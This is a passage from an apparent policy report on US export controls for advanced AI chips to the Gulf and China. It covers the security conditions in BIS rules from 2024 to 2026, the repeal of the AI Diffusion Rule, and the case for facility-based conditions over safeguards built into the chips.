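Microsoft's licences left an American company in charge of the chips, but G42 wanted to own chips itself. G42 told Semafor (*G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, 2025) that its security met or exceeded licence conditions. Semafor also reports that G42 had obtained some licences for NVIDIA chips under Biden. In October 2025 the Trump administration approved exports to the UAE, but only for American companies, after the UAE agreed to invest in the United States in return.

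Semafor describes G42's data centers in unusual detail, based largely on the company's account. G42 used only Western hardware and physically separated its computing equipment from systems such as cameras and cooling, so that an attacker who broke into a camera could not reach the servers. It screened customers, workers and visitors, and it did not allow Chinese nationals to work there, a stricter condition than those Axios's sources described for Microsoft. It also monitored activity in real time, looking for changes in computing load that might mean a customer was training a very large model.

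In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 and to Humain, an AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance continuously. It gave no details of the requirements but wrote that BIS "is engaging with the companies" about them, so some terms may still have been undecided when the department announced the approvals.

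G42 announced that a compliance framework it had developed, the Regulated Technology Environment, would govern the chips and had been approved under BIS guidelines. It is hard to tell from the announcement whether BIS wrote the security standard or accepted one written by G42. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) recommends publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for AI exports to the Gulf.

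The Commerce Department said the approvals would promote "continued American AI dominance" and followed US partnership agreements with both countries. It did not explain why it thought conditions on the two companies would be enough, or say whether it had considered safeguards built into the chips.

Without access to the licences, outsiders cannot tell how often G42 and Humain must report, whether the reports include the chips' serial numbers, whether US officials may visit unannounced, or what happens to the chips after a serious breach. They also cannot rule out that BIS required an on-chip mechanism, such as location verification, in one of the licences, though nothing the companies or officials have announced suggests that it did.

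Much of the public information about compliance also comes from interested parties. In November 2025 Smith, who sat on G42's board, said the company had made "enormous progress" with the systems it needed to comply with US law, according to ARY News' *Microsoft to invest over $15 billion in UAE*. He may well be right.

### The rule on H200-class chips for China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a similar method for China itself, and this time it published the conditions. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. NVIDIA's H200, a successor to the H100 with more and faster memory, qualifies. BIS justified the change by citing the national security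 benefits of American leadership in AI.

An exporter can get case-by-case review only if it certifies a series of facts. Several of them concern the Chinese buyer and its data center:

- The chips are not for a military or military-intelligence user, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and no party to the deal is on the Entity List.
- The buyer has procedures for checking its customers, so that none of those barred parties can use the chips remotely. The exporter must describe the procedures to BIS.
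- The exporter has given BIS a list of the intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran. Companies count if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of the eight.
- If the buyer rents out computing power, neither it nor its customers will pass on model weights trained on the chips to users whom the exporter has not disclosed, unless BIS agrees. They also will not give barred parties remote access to algorithms trained on the chips.
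- The exporter has described the physical security at the buyer's site.

BIS wanted the condition on model weights to stop a model trained in China from reaching, for example, the Chinese military, whereas the protection of weights in the Gulf was meant to prevent the theft of American models. Read literally, the clause would also prevent a developer that rents these chips from putting its weights online for anyone to download, as many Chinese developers do. BIS did not discuss this in the preamble.

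BIS also requires an independent laboratory to confirm the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed before each shipment leaves the United States. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the tests there, and have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a representative sample of its own choosing instead of every chip. The case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, so a chip made in Taiwan would have to pass through the United States first to qualify.

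The tests would detect an exporter's attempt to ship a more powerful chip than it had declared, but they do not control what happens to the chip in China. BIS did not require a feature that would report the chip's location or limit its use, and again relied on the buyer's conduct instead.

The remaining conditions protect American supply. An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them. The total computing power of a chip model exported to China and Macau also cannot exceed half of what US customers have received of that model. For example, if a company had shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could export up to 200,000 to China and Macau.

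The published terms for a data center in China are in some ways less strict than those BIS published in 2024 for one in Abu Dhabi. BIS asked for descriptions of the buyer's data center but set no minimum standard for it. The terms do not require reports after delivery or access for US inspectors, both of which BIS had required of a Data Center VEU. However, BIS said it would routinely check the exporter's certifications by any method it considered appropriate, and it could add further duties to a licence.

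BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China. A Chinese cloud provider therefore has a better chance of getting a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Dubai, even though US officials would probably find it easier to inspect the chips in Dubai. BIS expected the new policy to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

### Approved companies in the UAE stop needing licences

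In July 2026 BIS went further in the UAE by dropping the licence requirement for selected recipients. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the requirement for the country as a whole but exempts Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American companies and their subsidiaries. The law firm Steptoe identifies the two Emirati companies as G42 and its affiliate Core42. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple and xAI among the American companies.

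Licence conditions do not apply to shipments that need no licence. In the preamble, BIS listed no physical security, cybersecurity or reporting duties for the approved companies, and it did not explain what would happen to the conditions in earlier licences. The general bans on particular users and uses still apply. In *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis predicts that the security measures Emirati companies developed for earlier approvals will shape what Washington expects of other companies in the region. If so, the old conditions would remain as an informal standard.

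BIS was also much more open about diplomatic and commercial motives than it had been in 2024. It cited the UAE's help against Iran and its investments in the United States, which BIS valued at over $1 trillion. On security, BIS wrote that it keeps an export control officer in the UAE and works with the authorities there to prevent diversion.

In the same document, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company linked to President Trump's family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the rule and its national security risks.

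G42 and Core42's exemption ends on 6 April 2027 unless they "become U.S. companies" by then or BIS approves them again. Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define what becoming a US company would involve. It could mean anything from registering a parent company in Delaware to selling control to American owners, which would have very different effects on who is responsible for the chips.

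## The January 2025 security standards and their repeal

In its last days in office, the Biden administration replaced the loose requirements of October 2024 with a detailed security standard for foreign data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security published the standard on 15 January 2025 as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on 15 May. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it formally rescinded it. No operator ever had to meet the standard, but it is still the most detailed public account of what US officials thought a secure data center needed.

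### Limits on chips for most of the world

BIS extended the licence requirement for upper-tier chips to every country, with exceptions. Companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could still buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they would respect certain limits. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of Group D:5. It set numerical limits for all other countries, including the UAE, Poland and Switzerland.

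Each year, a buyer in one of these other countries could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 26.9 million, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Suppliers needed a licence for larger orders, and BIS would presume approval until the country had received 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, between 2025 and 2027. After that it would refuse. The order for 10,000 H100s by the invented company Marsa Cloud would have used a fifth of the UAE's limit. BIS could raise a country's limit by up to 100 percent if its government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

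Validated end-user status offered a way past these limits. In 2024 the program's main benefit to operators had been speed, since they could apply for ordinary licences instead. Now BIS wrote that the country limits would "encourage such entities to meet the conditions" for validated status. An operator planning a very large data center would have had to accept the security standard or build a smaller one.

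### Universal and national approvals

BIS split Data Center VEU into two kinds of approval. *Universal* status was for companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in the United States or one of the 18 partner countries. It allowed them to build data centers anywhere outside Macau and Group D:5. *National* status was open to companies from the remaining countries, and each approval covered one country. Microsoft could have applied once for all its foreign data centers, while G42 would have needed a separate approval for each country, including the UAE.

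BIS limited universal holders by the share of their computing power that they placed in different parts of the world. Suppose an American company and its affiliates own a million H100s:

- At least 500,000 must stay in the United States.
- At most 250,000 can be outside the United States and the partner countries.
- At most 70,000 can be in any single country outside that group, such as the UAE.

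The company could send more chips to the UAE only if it also owned more elsewhere. A company from a partner country had the same 25 and 7 percent limits but did not have to keep half its computing power at home.

National holders had a fixed limit for each country, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to 5.06 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). BIS wrote that these amounts corresponded to clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

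The limits were looser than they look because each national holder had its own limit, and its chips did not count against the country's limit of 790 million. Three approved companies in the UAE could together have owned about 960,000 H100s in 2027. Chips that were lost, broken or resold also stopped counting toward the limits. Unless BIS checked what had happened to those chips, a dishonest operator could have sold some to a smuggler, reported them as broken and bought replacements.

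BIS also clarified who should apply when a company rented space or hired someone else to run its machines, which the 2024 rule had left unclear. Under the new rule, the owner of the chips had to apply and tell BIS about any other companies involved. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own approval.

When BIS first approved a universal applicant, it could not add conditions beyond the published standard. It could add them for a national applicant, depending on the risks of the location. In January 2025 BIS also wrote host-government assurances into the regulatory text for the first time, but inconsistently. One passage says that officials "may" seek these assurances before approving a national applicant, while another makes an arrangement between the US and host governments a condition of eligibility.

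### Foreign ties and ownership

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the standard in supplement no. 10 to part 748 of the EAR. The supplement's 19 paragraphs covered a company's owners and business partners as well as its buildings and computers.

An approved company could have no ties to "military end users" or "military-intelligence end users", as the EAR define them. Ties included research agreements and joint activities, and the ban extended to parent companies and subsidiaries. The company also had to be free of ownership, control or influence connected with Macau or a D:5 country. BIS judged this using factors from the National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, the US rules for private companies that handle classified information. It added other factors, including the company's finances and "counterintelligence concerns" about its leaders.

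BIS also applied the Treasury Department's limits on American investment in Chinese technology to approved companies, even if they were not American. An Emirati company could therefore have lost its chip supply for making an investment in China that was legal in the UAE. This might have affected G42, whose divested Chinese holdings had reportedly gone to a fund overseen by its chairman.

The January 2025 supply chain standard was narrower than BIS's 2024 request for a plan to keep all Chinese equipment out of the data center. It banned advanced chips and networking equipment made by companies from Macau or D:5 countries, and equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, but it would have allowed other Chinese equipment, such as cooling pumps.

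### Buildings, networks and staff

In 2024 BIS had asked applicants to describe their security without telling them what level would be enough. In supplement no. 10 it answered mainly by pointing to existing US government standards:

- *NIST 800-53* is a catalogue of security controls. Data centers had to apply it at the level of FedRAMP High, the most demanding tier in the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, and add nine further controls.
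- *FIPS 199* is a scale for rating how much harm a loss of information would cause. Operators had to give the weights of advanced models the highest rating for confidentiality, integrity and availability.
- *Unified Facilities Criteria 4-010-05* is a Defense Department building standard for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Three of its provisions applied.
- *Deploying AI Systems Securely* is guidance from the National Security Agency. Operators had to follow all its best practices, together with related goals from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).
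- CISA's *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* is advice on detecting employees who might steal or sabotage. Operators had to base a program on it.

An outside assessor had to attest each year that the data center complied with the NIST controls. In 2024, US officials were the only outsiders with a stated role in checking a site, and their visits had no set frequency.

The table compares three duties with their 2024 versions, which are in the Federal Register text of October 2024.

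| Duty | October 2024 | January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cybersecurity | A plan, which the preamble said should follow "relevant NIST standards" | NIST 800-53 at the FedRAMP High level, with a yearly outside assessment |
| Physical security | A description of the protection at each site, with round-the-clock monitoring as an example | No windows in server areas, and either a guard patrol at all hours or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response |
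| Staff | A personnel security plan, with further limits possible in the approval letter | No unescorted access for anyone who has worked for a D:5 government or a company on the Entity List |

The staff rule depended on employment history, not nationality. A Chinese citizen who had only worked for European companies could have qualified, but an Emirati engineer who had once worked for Huawei, which is on the Entity List, could not. Former employees of other Chinese companies needed extra vetting. G42's later ban on Chinese nationals would exclude the Chinese citizen but would not, by itself, exclude the Emirati engineer.

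The reporting requirements changed less than the security requirements. Every 1 February and 1 August, approved companies had to account for their chips, including any they had lost or resold, at each facility. BIS still did not ask for serial numbers. It also kept the 2024 program's reports, due on 15 January and 15 July, so an operator would have had four reporting deadlines a year.

For those older reports, BIS no longer required a description of how the operator was using its computing power, and it required a customer list only from national holders. The largest American cloud companies would therefore have had to tell BIS less about their customers than under the 2024 rule. They still had to keep usage logs, which BIS could examine in its periodic reviews or on request.

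BIS also set the first deadline for reporting an incident, giving companies 30 days to report theft, loss or tampering. But this duty was in a paragraph on protecting chips during shipment. If chips were stolen from the racks months later, the company's clearest duty was to include the missing chips in its next half-yearly account.

### Protecting model weights

BIS stated its concern about stolen model weights much more openly than in 2024. It wrote that thieves could copy weights and instantly send them anywhere in the world, and that a single theft could do extreme damage. The rule therefore required a licence for the unpublished weights of "closed" models trained with at least 10²⁶ computational operations.

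Supplement no. 10 barred approved companies from training such models outside the United States and the partner countries without permission. They could store the models elsewhere, but only in facilities owned or operated by a company from the United States or a partner country. Microsoft could have kept an advanced American model in its own data center in Abu Dhabi, but G42 could not have kept one in a data center it both owned and ran.

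Operators had to keep the weights on devices that no other organisation used. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights. If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering users' questions, and secure it against extraction.

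For example, suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. To copy them out within six months, a thief would need to transfer about 63,000 bytes a second. That is roughly 10,000 words of English a second, and a popular chatbot could easily produce more. Its operator could still have offered the chatbot, but could not have given customers general access to the machine running it.

These measures address theft over a network. The guards, staff checks and building standards would have had to stop an employee from carrying a copy out of the data center.

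### Why the main security duties would have started later

BIS delayed three paragraphs of the rule until 15 January 2026, eight months after the rest. Paragraph 14 contained the NIST controls and the physical requirements, paragraph 15 contained the AI-specific cybersecurity requirements, and paragraph 18 contained the staff checks. Until then, applicants could certify that they would comply by that date.

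The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it was delaying compliance with the rule in general because companies needed time to understand the new requirements and comment on them. It did not explain the longer delay for these paragraphs, which was probably because they required building work, new networks and an outside assessment, whereas much of the remaining standard consisted of disclosures and promises.

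The delay would also have weakened the standard at first, because an approved company could have received tens of thousands of chips in the summer of 2025 and run them for months before it had to meet the main security requirements.

### What BIS asked of the chips

BIS came closest to requiring an on-chip mechanism in two short passages. In the first, it asked national applicants to describe how they could verify that their chips had not left the approved country, and suggested measuring "ping times to nearby secure servers". A ping is a short message that a computer answers automatically. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the answer arrives within two milliseconds of the ping, the computer is at most about 200 kilometres away.

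This is a simple form of *location verification*, a technical check that a chip is where its owner says it is. But BIS asked only for an overview of the applicant's ability to do it, set no required accuracy or frequency, and did not ask universal applicants for an overview. An ordinary server can answer a ping, so an applicant might have met the request without any special feature in the chips. The applicant would then have needed another way to show that the answer came from a server holding the licensed chips.

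The second passage is in paragraph 14, where BIS required "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering". The wording could cover features inside a chip, but also sealed server cases or software that detects unauthorised changes, and BIS did not specify which it meant.

BIS did not offer operators larger limits or lighter duties for using chips that could report their location or restrict their own use. In October 2023 it had offered to consider exempting chips with built-in technical limits, but the January 2025 rule contained no such exemption, and BIS did not explain why. Officials may have thought the technology was not ready, or may have had too little time before the change of administration. The ping suggestion shows that some of them were thinking about technical checks to supplement, rather than replace, secure buildings.

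### Objections and the drafters' defence

Morrison Foerster reports that industry and US partners and allies protested the chip rule, but does not describe their arguments. Companies had several obvious grounds for complaint in the text of the rule.

Cost was one problem with the standards. FedRAMP High involves hundreds of controls. American cloud companies that sell to US agencies may already have met them, but a new operator in the Gulf would have had to start from nothing and might have had to rebuild its server rooms. Assessors also had to be recognised by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level, and there may not have been enough of them for a sudden wave of foreign data centers.

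Companies could also expect delays. Even after approval, a universal holder had to give BIS 180 days' notice before the first chips went to a new data center. National applicants had to apply country by country and might have had to wait for two governments to negotiate. If either government later ended the arrangement, the operator could lose its status after paying for the building.

Chipmakers had the most reason to worry about lost sales. The limits applied even to customers in countries with no reputation for smuggling, and Poland, a NATO member, had the same limit as Kazakhstan. A customer that reached the limit might have delayed its project or looked for a supplier outside American control. This probably also explains some of the allied governments' objections.

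The standard was much more specific than its predecessor but left BIS considerable discretion, so an applicant could pass every technical test and still fail. Applicants needed a "credible plan" for security and human rights, and BIS could weigh "any other factor" that might give foreign interests control over the company.

In the preamble, BIS defended the worldwide licence requirement as the most effective way to address the risks of large exports. It again cited reports of Chinese companies buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, and wrote that some risk remained even in an allied country with strong export controls. It also argued that the exceptions would leave most trade unaffected, and that publishing the limits three years ahead would make them predictable.

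In the preamble, BIS also explained why it favoured facility-based conditions. Validated status would let companies acquire large clusters if they agreed to "concrete, verifiable, and robust security measures". BIS added that American developers might need to build clusters and store their models abroad to stay ahead, so refusing exports would also have harmed the United States.

These are reasonable arguments for having a security standard, but much weaker arguments for this particular one. BIS did not explain why data centers needed FedRAMP High rather than a cheaper level, or estimate what compliance would cost operators. It expected the whole rule to add 800 submissions and estimated that a typical one would take 29.6 minutes, about the same unrealistic figure as in 2024.

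### From non-enforcement to repeal

BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. According to Morrison Foerster, the form of the replacement was not fully settled. The rule's text stayed in the regulations, and companies were unsure which parts still applied, especially the parts that had only restated earlier BIS guidance.

The security standard also remained in the text of the regulations, although the government had said it would not enforce the rule. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, an online copy of the regulation, still showed all of supplement no. 10 in late August 2026, seven months after the delayed deadline for the main security duties. A company reading only the regulations would have concluded that it needed windowless server rooms to qualify.

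The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced limits on remote access. BIS wrote in its summary that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced" and that it was formalising the May 2025 decision. It did not say there whether the security standard had been too strict, too weak or too expensive. According to the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council both directed the work on the new rule and wrote it. The reasons for the repeal may therefore have come from outside BIS, which wrote the standard.

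According to Morrison Foerster, the repeal removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the licence requirement for model weights, but kept the worldwide reach of US controls over chips made abroad with American technology. It also kept an exception for companies that need controlled chips for manufacturing. Several duties in supplement no. 10 covered only models on the part of the control list for model weights, so without that control they would have nothing to apply to.

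### What remains of the Data Center VEU program

The Data Center VEU program has probably survived in its October 2024 form, though this is an inference. The program predates the AI Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule amends part 748, which contains the program, and BIS said the repeal covers the earlier rule's worldwide licence requirement and its "other regulatory changes". Those changes included universal and national status and supplement no. 10, so undoing them should restore the single approval of 2024, with its unspecified cybersecurity plan and individually written conditions. But BIS did not mention the program in its summary of the new rule or in the press release, and it kept some parts of the AI Diffusion Rule.

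If the 2024 wording is back in force, the program may now cover more countries than it did originally, because the new licence requirements for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil would make those countries eligible. Operators there would for the first time have a reason to apply.

BIS has probably never approved a data center under the program. Its public list of validated end-users, supplement no. 7 to part 748, included no data centers when the program began. The best-known approvals since then were individual licences for Microsoft, G42 and Humain, the companies that seemed best suited to the program. BIS may have added a less prominent operator to the list later.

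## The case for placing the duties on the facility

BIS explained fairly thoroughly why it wanted trusted foreign data centers to have American chips, but it wrote much less about why it put the security duties on operators instead of asking chipmakers to build safeguards into the hardware. Anyone making the case for that choice has to piece it together from the rules and from officials' remarks on related matters.

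### What officials said about the choice

In its October 2024 Federal Register preamble, BIS wrote that advanced chips could go into "highly trusted environments" even in countries where exporters needed a licence. It promised to review applicants against detailed criteria that officials could verify.

Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, made the same case in the agency's announcement, saying that officials would vet applicants rigorously so that every approval came with suitable safeguards. Thea Rozman Kendler, the assistant secretary for export administration, promised easier access to American technology for data centers that showed "commitment to the highest security standards".

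Estevez described the AI Diffusion Rule as a way to put security requirements on data centers while letting ordinary trade continue. He was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 14 January 2025, the day after BIS released the rule (CSIS transcript, *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, 2025). He defended the approach again in 2026, after leaving office, in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He said companies that wanted large numbers of chips should have cyber and physical protections and follow rules on remote access, and he called this "still good policy".

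Neither official compared these conditions with on-chip mechanisms in those statements, and neither did BIS in its October 2024 and January 2025 preambles. Other officials may have made the comparison elsewhere, such as in testimony to Congress. The only evidence in these documents that officials preferred facility-based conditions is that they adopted them.

Officials knew about the alternative, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had described groups of chips with a slow outside connection in its October 2023 request for ideas. A group could contain up to 256 AI chips, and its outside connection would carry no more than 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. Sending a terabyte of updates through that connection would take about 17 minutes, and training a large model can require many thousands of such exchanges. The chips would identify others in their group by cryptographic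 signatures, using secret keys held in tamperproof hardware. BIS asked how soon companies could bring such products to market, what they would cost and whether there was demand for them.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, replied in February 2024 with *FLI Response to BIS* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2024), which argued for hardware safeguards and recommended a pilot program. A month earlier, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) had proposed chips that would work only with a regularly renewed licence key. In another report that December, CNAS (2024) noted growing interest in such mechanisms.

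The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may have weighed these ideas in private. In January 2025 it wrote that officials had consulted technical experts over the previous year on "the most effective means" of controlling the spread of advanced AI, but it did not list the means they had considered.

Estevez has also described the checklist that he and his colleagues used for major controls. They asked what they wanted to achieve, whether the control was likely to achieve it, whether they could enforce it, how it would affect industry, whether they needed allies, and how the adversary might retaliate. The list is sensible but has no step for comparing one kind of control with another.

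The January 2025 preamble is the closest BIS came to a general argument for regulating locations. BIS wrote that a strategy focused on the physical locations of model weights and large clusters of chips would let people around the world keep using advanced models through applications and programming interfaces. That is a reason to care where the chips are, but it does not settle whether an inspector or the chip itself should confirm the location.

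Six more specific reasons could explain the choice. Officials mentioned several as merits of the program, but in these documents they did not give any as a reason for not building controls into the chips.

### An existing program that could start at once

The older VEU program had a review committee, an application procedure and a requirement to admit US inspectors, so BIS could put the October 2024 rule into effect on the day it appeared in the Federal Register. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers*, Kendler had already said in April 2024 that BIS wanted to expand the program so that more exporters could sell to credible foreign customers without applying for a licence.

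The presidential election was five weeks away, which probably mattered too, although no official said so about this rule. Estevez later said that BIS had rushed out its January 2025 rules because a new team could lose months learning how to issue them. A hardware program would have needed years of support from people he could not choose.

However, the existing program allowed BIS to set requirements for both facilities and chips. Under the same legal authority, it could have written a location check into an approval letter alongside the guards and access logs. It could also have issued a hardware requirement without consulting the public, as it had done with the VEU rule. The main advantage of facility requirements was practical, because an operator could hire guards in October 2024, whereas only a year earlier BIS had asked how long it would take to bring its own hardware idea to market.

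Even that advantage came to little, because BIS has probably never approved a data center under the program.

### Ordinary chips, including those already on sale

Rules about guards and customers work for any chip in the building, whatever its age or manufacturer, while a new hardware feature protects only the chips that have it. If BIS had waited for chipmakers to redesign their products, it would have had to either delay exports to the Gulf or allow them with neither kind of safeguard.

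This reason is an inference, though a fairly safe one, and it matches Brad Smith's reasoning about how Microsoft would protect model weights.

Chaudhry and Klein disputed that hardware safeguards required a redesign. They told BIS that NVIDIA's A100 and H100 and Google's AI chips already had some form of security module that could hold encryption keys. The H100 also had a "secure enclave", which blocks access to chosen parts of its memory. In their view, chipmakers could build on these features without serious cost.

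FLI and a startup called Mithril Security had run an AI model on a borrower's computer without letting the borrower see the weights. The model's owner could measure how much the borrower used it and shut it down remotely. But the demonstration ran on Intel's general-purpose processors instead of AI chips, and Chaudhry and Klein of FLI wrote that it was not necessarily ready for use because of its performance and its vulnerability to certain hardware attacks.

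They also expected enforcement to rely heavily at first on export restrictions and cooperation from data centers and cloud providers. Chips could take over most of the enforcement later. So even these advocates of hardware safeguards accepted something like the 2024 approach as a starting point.

The shortage of suitable chips is a good reason to start with facilities, but it does little to justify setting no requirements for future chips. BIS could have announced in 2024 that chips sold after a certain date would need a particular feature, much as it later gave operators until January 2026 to meet its main security duties.

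### Duties that only an organisation can carry out

A facility's operator can interview job applicants and find out who owns its customers, which controls built into a chip cannot do. In the hypothetical case of Marsa Cloud, a reliable location check would probably have exposed the manager who sold 64 servers to a broker. But it would not have flagged the second Singapore firm, because the chips it rented never left Abu Dhabi.

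This is the best of the six reasons, and the one best supported by an official's own words. Estevez said at CSIS that thieves could steal model weights, and that people could gain access to a model and then run it in their own country. He told The Wire China that diversion had not been his main concern in the Middle East, but that he had certainly worried about Chinese companies using chips there remotely. He also doubted that smugglers could supply as many chips as China needed. An official with those priorities would have had little reason to wait for chips that could report their location.

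But Estevez gave that account in 2026, and it doesn't fit well with what officials wrote and said at the time. BIS had extended the licence requirement to the Gulf in October 2023 specifically to prevent diversion. In a Georgetown University newsletter article, *Commerce Considering Country-Specific Chip Export Caps*, Friedland (2024) described growing concern among policymakers that some chips bound for the Middle East were really going to China. Estevez may have disagreed with his colleagues, or later events may have affected his memory.

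Chip controls can also address some of the risks that facility duties are meant to cover. Hardware cannot vet staff, but it can reduce the damage a dishonest employee can do. If Marsa's chips had kept the weights encrypted even from Marsa, the night technician would have had nothing useful to copy. Similarly, the limit that BIS outlined in 2023 would have restricted the size of the models a tenant could train, whoever owned the tenant.

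Operators also have to want to carry out their duties. When a student at the CSIS event asked how far BIS could enforce its new restrictions on advanced models, Estevez replied that companies would protect their own weights out of self-interest. That is plausible for a developer that owns a model, but less so for a data center company that stores someone else's, which is the kind of company BIS proposed to approve.

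### Bargaining with host governments

BIS wanted assurances from host governments that could cover a country's own export controls as well as the data center. One company's application could therefore help the United States obtain a commitment from a foreign government. In the announcement, Kendler spoke of working with "partner governments".

Estevez described the AI Diffusion Rule in much the same way in 2026. Once a country reached an agreement with the United States, a vetted company there could obtain more chips than it was likely to need in a short time. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked licence applicants who wanted to exceed their country's limit to name the foreign officials it should contact about assurances.

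A feature built into every chip would give less reason for such talks. A host government might also accept American visitors in a data center more readily than hardware that a foreign power could switch off. Both points are speculative, and BIS published nothing about how Gulf governments viewed either option.

The bargaining power came from the chips, not the type of safeguard. Washington could also have withheld H100s until a government agreed to location checks. An on-chip mechanism might have reduced the need for assurances, since it could keep working if the host government lost interest in enforcing them.

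The US also keeps its bargaining power only as long as officials are willing to refuse licences. Estevez said in 2026 that he saw no problem with the Trump administration's chip deals in the Gulf if they included rules on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access. That July, BIS dropped the licence requirement for approved companies in the UAE without listing any physical security or cybersecurity duties in return.

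### Conditions that officials could adjust or withdraw

Because BIS planned to write each approval letter individually, it could have tailored the conditions to each operator and changed them as it learned more. A chipmaker cannot easily change a chip's hardware after selling it, although it can update the software that runs on the chip.

BIS had recently learned how hard it was to write technical rules for chips. Estevez told the CSIS audience that his team had set the 2022 threshold wrongly and that hardly anyone on the team had ever made a semiconductor. Gregory Allen, who interviewed him, pointed out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a competitive model on H800s, chips that the threshold had allowed.

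BIS took a year to revise that threshold. A similar mistake in a mandatory chip feature would have affected every chip sold in the meantime, while BIS could correct an approval letter by sending a new one. Estevez did not make this argument himself, but it would explain some caution about hardware.

The power to withdraw an approval is much weaker, since the operator would keep its working chips. Under the January 2024 proposal from CNAS, a chip's security module would periodically require a new licence key from the manufacturer or a regulator. Officials could then disable the chips of an owner who had violated an export agreement or refused a required check. If the module withstood attack, officials would have more power over a dishonest operator than they had under the VEU program.

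Individually written conditions also require a lot of staff, and BIS was short-staffed. In January 2025 Estevez said that his budget had been almost flat since 2010, apart from money for a new office with other duties. Over the same period, the licensing workload had at least doubled and the licences had become more complex. BIS's computer system was so old that staff had to search manually to find out which licences the agency had granted to companies on the Entity List.

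In 2026 he told The Wire China that BIS had about 175 enforcement agents, too few to stop someone from lawfully exporting a foreign-made chip to one country and then smuggling it to another. His own checklist included whether officials could enforce a control, and by that standard the shortage of agents is the most serious objection to the 2024 choice. BIS could probably have supervised the ten or so applicants it expected, but it would have struggled to give a hundred data centers the same attention.

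### Speed and cost for exporters

The program's commercial appeal was obvious from the start. Freifeld wrote in the Reuters report *US sets new rule that could spur AI chip shipments* that the rule could ease chip shipments to data centers in the Middle East. BIS presented the lighter paperwork as a benefit to industry. It did not mention that the change would also have reduced the work of its own licensing officers, which must have been welcome at an agency whose workload had doubled.

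Friedland interpreted the program and the chip export limits officials were then discussing as an attempt to preserve a "lucrative" trade while keeping the chips out of the wrong hands. Estevez's remarks at CSIS are consistent with that. He said he wanted NVIDIA to succeed, and that harming a company so much that the United States lost its ability to innovate would itself be a national security risk. He was talking about export controls in general, but a mandatory chip feature could also have hurt chipmakers through redesign and testing costs and lost sales to customers who distrusted the feature.

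The size of those costs is unknown. BIS had asked for cost estimates in 2023 but published none in the preambles of October 2024 or January 2025. Without an estimate, nobody can be sure that facility-based conditions were cheaper overall. They did spare chipmakers the expense of designing a feature, but a chipmaker could have spread that expense over hundreds of thousands of chips, whereas each operator had to pay for its own guards, security plans and reports.

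Facility-based conditions can also hinder trade. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (February 2026) discussed export requirements that included limits on remote access, and described a heated debate in industry, the executive branch and Congress. Some thought the controls were too weak, while others thought they were so strict that sales were effectively impossible.

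A rule about chips would not necessarily have slowed exports either. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, published by rebuilding.tech, proposes that buyers in less trusted countries be allowed fewer ordinary chips without a licence than the roughly 1,700 a year that BIS allowed in January 2025. They could make up the difference with chips that had passed a new government "High Security" certification. Chipmakers would have a commercial reason to add the safeguards, and buyers could get more chips without waiting for officials to assess their data centers.

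## The case for safeguards in the chip, and how ready they were

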